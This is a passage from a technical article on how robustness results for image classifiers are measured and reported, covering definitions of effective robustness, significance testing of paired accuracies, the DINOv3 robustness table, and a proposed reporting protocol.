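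**Zero-shot results can also depend on the wording of the prompt.** *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses "This is an artistic rendering of" before the class name on ImageNet-R, "This is a sketch of a" on ImageNet-Sketch, and "This is a photo of a" on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. These prompts give the model information about the type of image, which someone using it in practice may not have. The paper doesn't measure how much this helps. OpenAI tested a related choice with CLIP and found that using each test set's own class names raised average effective robustness by 5 points, more than the gain reported for many methods.

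### Effective robustness under two definitions

Ponnock calls the retained share (shifted accuracy divided by standard accuracy) "effective robustness", while Taori and colleagues use the term for the distance from the baseline trend. Under Ponnock's definition, a score of 0.49 means that a model retains 49% of its standard accuracy, but under Taori's it means that the model is 49 percentage points above the trend.

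The two definitions agree when models have the same standard accuracy S. If β(S) is the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts, then

T₁/S > T₂/S and T₁ − β(S) > T₂ − β(S)

are both true exactly when T₁ > T₂, so both definitions rank the models by shifted accuracy alone. Ponnock points this out, and rests the study's main conclusions on comparisons at equal or nearly equal standard accuracy.

When standard accuracies differ, the definitions of robustness can give opposite results. Among 15 of the copying networks (12 of them trained with an extra penalty on their attention), those trained for longer retained a larger share of their accuracy under shift. The correlation between stopping point and this ratio was +0.98. Ponnock found correlations of −0.56 to −0.85 between stopping point and distance from the trend, depending on which models were used to fit the trend. Longer training raised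 shifted accuracy, but by less than the trend predicted from the rise in standard accuracy. For two of the three seeds, the fine-tuned network was more robust than the interrupted one by the ratio but less robust by distance from the trend.

Ponnock added this check after seeing the results and treats it as rough. The trend comes from at most 24 models, with standard accuracies only between 82.5% and 89.3%, which is too narrow a range to estimate its slope well. Ponnock is unusually open about the clash of names, which a reader who compared only the study's abstract with Taori and colleagues' paper would miss.

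### Averages over different lists of test sets

The DINOv3 paper reports results for nine networks on the same test sets, and the table shows four of them. PE-core, from Meta, and SigLIP 2, from Google, were both trained on images with captions. The figures are accuracies in percent, except for ImageNet-C, where they are mean corruption errors and lower is better.

| Network | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet | C (error) |
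|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| PE-core | 89.3 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* uses V2, Sketch, A and R as its shifted versions of ImageNet. DINOv3's average gain over DINOv2 on those four is 5.8 points. Wortsman and colleagues averaged over the same four plus ObjectNet, and on those five datasets the gain between the same two networks is 7.1 points.

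The choice of test sets can change which network scores higher. SigLIP 2 leads DINOv3 by 0.6 points on average over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Adding ImageNet-A to the average puts DINOv3 ahead by 0.1 points.

*Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) lists ImageNet-O among its ImageNet shifts. ImageNet-O tests whether a model can identify objects as outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so an average that includes it mixes this task with classification.

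### When a one-point difference is more than chance

Suppose two models classify the same 10,000 images. Model A gets 70.5% right and model B 69.5%. If p₁ and p₂ are these accuracies as fractions and n is the number of images, the usual 95% margin for the difference is

1.96 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

which is about 1.3 points, so a one-point difference could be chance. But this formula assumes that each model saw its own random sample of images. The models in fact saw the same images, and an image that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Suppose the individual results were as follows.

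| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 6,450 | 600 |
| **A wrong** | 500 | 2,450 |

The 8,900 images on which both are right or both are wrong can't favour either model. Only the other 1,100 can. If A alone is right on b images and B alone on c, the margin is

1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 600 and c = 500, the 95% margin of error is about 0.65 points. The interval for the one-point difference therefore runs from roughly 0.35 to 1.65 points, which excludes zero. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results of this kind, gives a p-value of about 0.003.

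A reader needs both models' results for each image to calculate this margin, because the two accuracies give only a range. Wei and colleagues give limits on how far the right answers on clean and altered images can overlap, and the same limits apply to the right answers of two models. With 7,050 and 6,950 right answers, the number of images that only one model gets right could be from 100 to 6,000, so the margin could be from 0.2 to 1.5 points. The one-point difference is larger than the margin if that number is below about 2,600.

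**Both margins apply only to the two networks already trained.** They describe how those networks would compare on more images of the same kind, not how the result would change if someone trained the models again. In Ponnock's results, the 95% interval for the deficit was 4.5 to 7.0 points for the seed that stopped earliest and 0.7 to 2.9 points for the seed that stopped last. These intervals don't overlap, although they describe the same comparison with different seeds.

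The paper on text encoders compares two CLIP designs, one with a tiny text network and one with a giant one, each trained three times. The tiny version had the higher average zero-shot score with every seed, by 1.02, 1.08 and 0.32 points. If two papers had each reported a single run of one of the designs, the difference could have been between 0.30 and 1.55 points, depending on the runs.

The researchers report a p-value of 0.04 for this difference, using a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test gives about 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 1.9 points. This was a hard test because they deliberately chose the pair with the smallest difference in their study, but three runs are few for measuring a gain of less than a point.

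In the invented case, suppose that A and B vary between runs as much as ResNet-18 does on ImageNet-Sketch, where the standard deviation was 0.257 points. The difference between single runs would then have a margin of about 0.7 points from training alone. Combining this with the paired margin of 0.65 gives nearly one point, which leaves A's lead on the edge of significance. (This slightly overstates the total, because the two sources of error overlap.)

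**Many comparisons make a chance finding likely.** If a method with no real effect is compared with its baseline on 20 independent test sets, the probability that at least one difference is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. One remedy, though rather strict, is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons the threshold is 0.0025, which A's lead over B would just miss. A single main comparison named in advance can still be tested at the 5% level.

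Gains are harder to dismiss when they are consistent. Shin and Kim report results for 385 combinations of network and shift, and their method matches or beats plain confidence on 382 by their main measure. A method with no effect would do worse than plain confidence about half the time. The 385 results aren't independent, since they come from only five networks and many of the shifts use the same photographs, but chance is still a poor explanation for such a one-sided count.

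### The DINOv3 robustness table

DINOv3 is a network with 6.7 billion parameters that learns from images without captions. To test it as a classifier, its developers left the network unchanged and trained one layer on top of it with ImageNet's labels. They did the same for eight other networks, trying the same 30 combinations of settings for every network and choosing among them using only the ImageNet validation images, not the shifted sets. The results table gives each shifted set its own column, so readers can compute their own averages.

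DINOv3 beats DINOv2 on every test set, and its leads of 12.6 points on ObjectNet and 10.0 on ImageNet-R are far larger than sampling error. PE-core beats DINOv3 by 2.1 points on ImageNet-A and 1.2 on ObjectNet. Both leads exceed even the wider margins of error for an unpaired comparison, which are about 1.0 and 0.8 points. DINOv3 has the lowest error on ImageNet-C.

The paper also describes the performance of PE-core and DINOv3 on the "cleaner" test sets as virtually the same, a conclusion its table supports less well. PE-core leads by 0.9 points on the ImageNet validation images but by only 0.2 on ImageNet-V2. With 10,000 images, the unpaired margin of error for the difference on ImageNet-V2 is about 1.1 points, so the result is consistent with a lead of 0.9 as well as with no lead. The results on ReaL, which relabels the original validation images more carefully, are better evidence, since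 both networks score 90.4%.

Three rows of the table come from an earlier paper on networks trained with labels, and an asterisk marks them as not directly comparable. The text still describes SigLIP 2 and PE-core as now better than the strongest of these networks on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. On ImageNet-A, PE-core leads by 5.2 points, and it may well still lead if all the models were tested under the same protocol. SigLIP 2 leads by 0.8 points, which would be within sampling error even under identical protocols.

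**The table doesn't show why DINOv3 improved.** It has six times as many parameters as DINOv2, and its training data and training method also changed. A smaller experiment in the paper isolates the effect of data selection. In shortened training runs, the team's selection of images gave 72.8% on ObjectNet, compared with 70.3% for unselected images from the same source. Selecting data carefully therefore helps, but the experiment doesn't show how much it contributed to the full gain of 12.6 points.

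Training data also complicate the comparison with ImageNet accuracy. One training step in ten used only ImageNet images, without their labels, and the team added web images to the training collection that resembled those in chosen datasets. The paper describes how the team assembled the collection but doesn't mention removing copies of the test images. Most of the collection comes from public Instagram posts, which probably include many drawings and other renditions.

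Readers can't work out how much accuracy DINOv3 loses on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A or ObjectNet, because the paper's table doesn't give the model's ImageNet accuracy on just the classes in each set. DINOv3 scores higher on ImageNet-R (91.1%) than on ImageNet (88.4%), probably because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes. The table also leaves out effective robustness, although the paper reports this score for object detection.

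It is also unclear from the description of the tests whether the ImageNet-C images were the released JPEG files. The table gives one result per network, with no margin of error. It would be unreasonable to expect a team to train a network of this size several times, but it could retrain the last layer several times with little compute.

Outsiders can recover some of the missing information for the largest network, because Meta released its trained last layer. For the five smaller transformers, Meta released only their accuracy on ReaL, without the last layers or ordinary ImageNet accuracy. *CanViT* (2026) therefore had to train new last layers for all five. The new layers matched or exceeded the official ReaL scores, which is reassuring about those scores, but the predictions behind the official scores are still missing.

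### A reporting protocol

1. Train the baseline with the same recipe as the new method and let both finish. If their standard accuracies differ, also compare versions with equal accuracy.
2. Test every model in the comparison yourself, and state the image size, resizing and crop.
3. Name the version of each test set. For ImageNet-C, say whether the images are the released JPEG files, and list the corruptions and severities.
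4. List the classes and how they were matched, and give standard accuracy on the same classes.
5. Print the exact prompts and class names used for zero-shot models.
6. Put the formula next to the name of every score.
7. Report each test set separately before averaging.
8. Train with several seeds if possible, and publish every run. If only one run is affordable, say so.
9. Name the main comparison in advance and state how many others were made.
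10. Describe the pretraining data, and say whether copies of the test images were removed.
11. Release each model's prediction for every image, with the image's file name. A class number fits in two bytes, so the predictions for all 3.75 million images of ImageNet-C take up 7.5 megabytes, plus one shared list of names.
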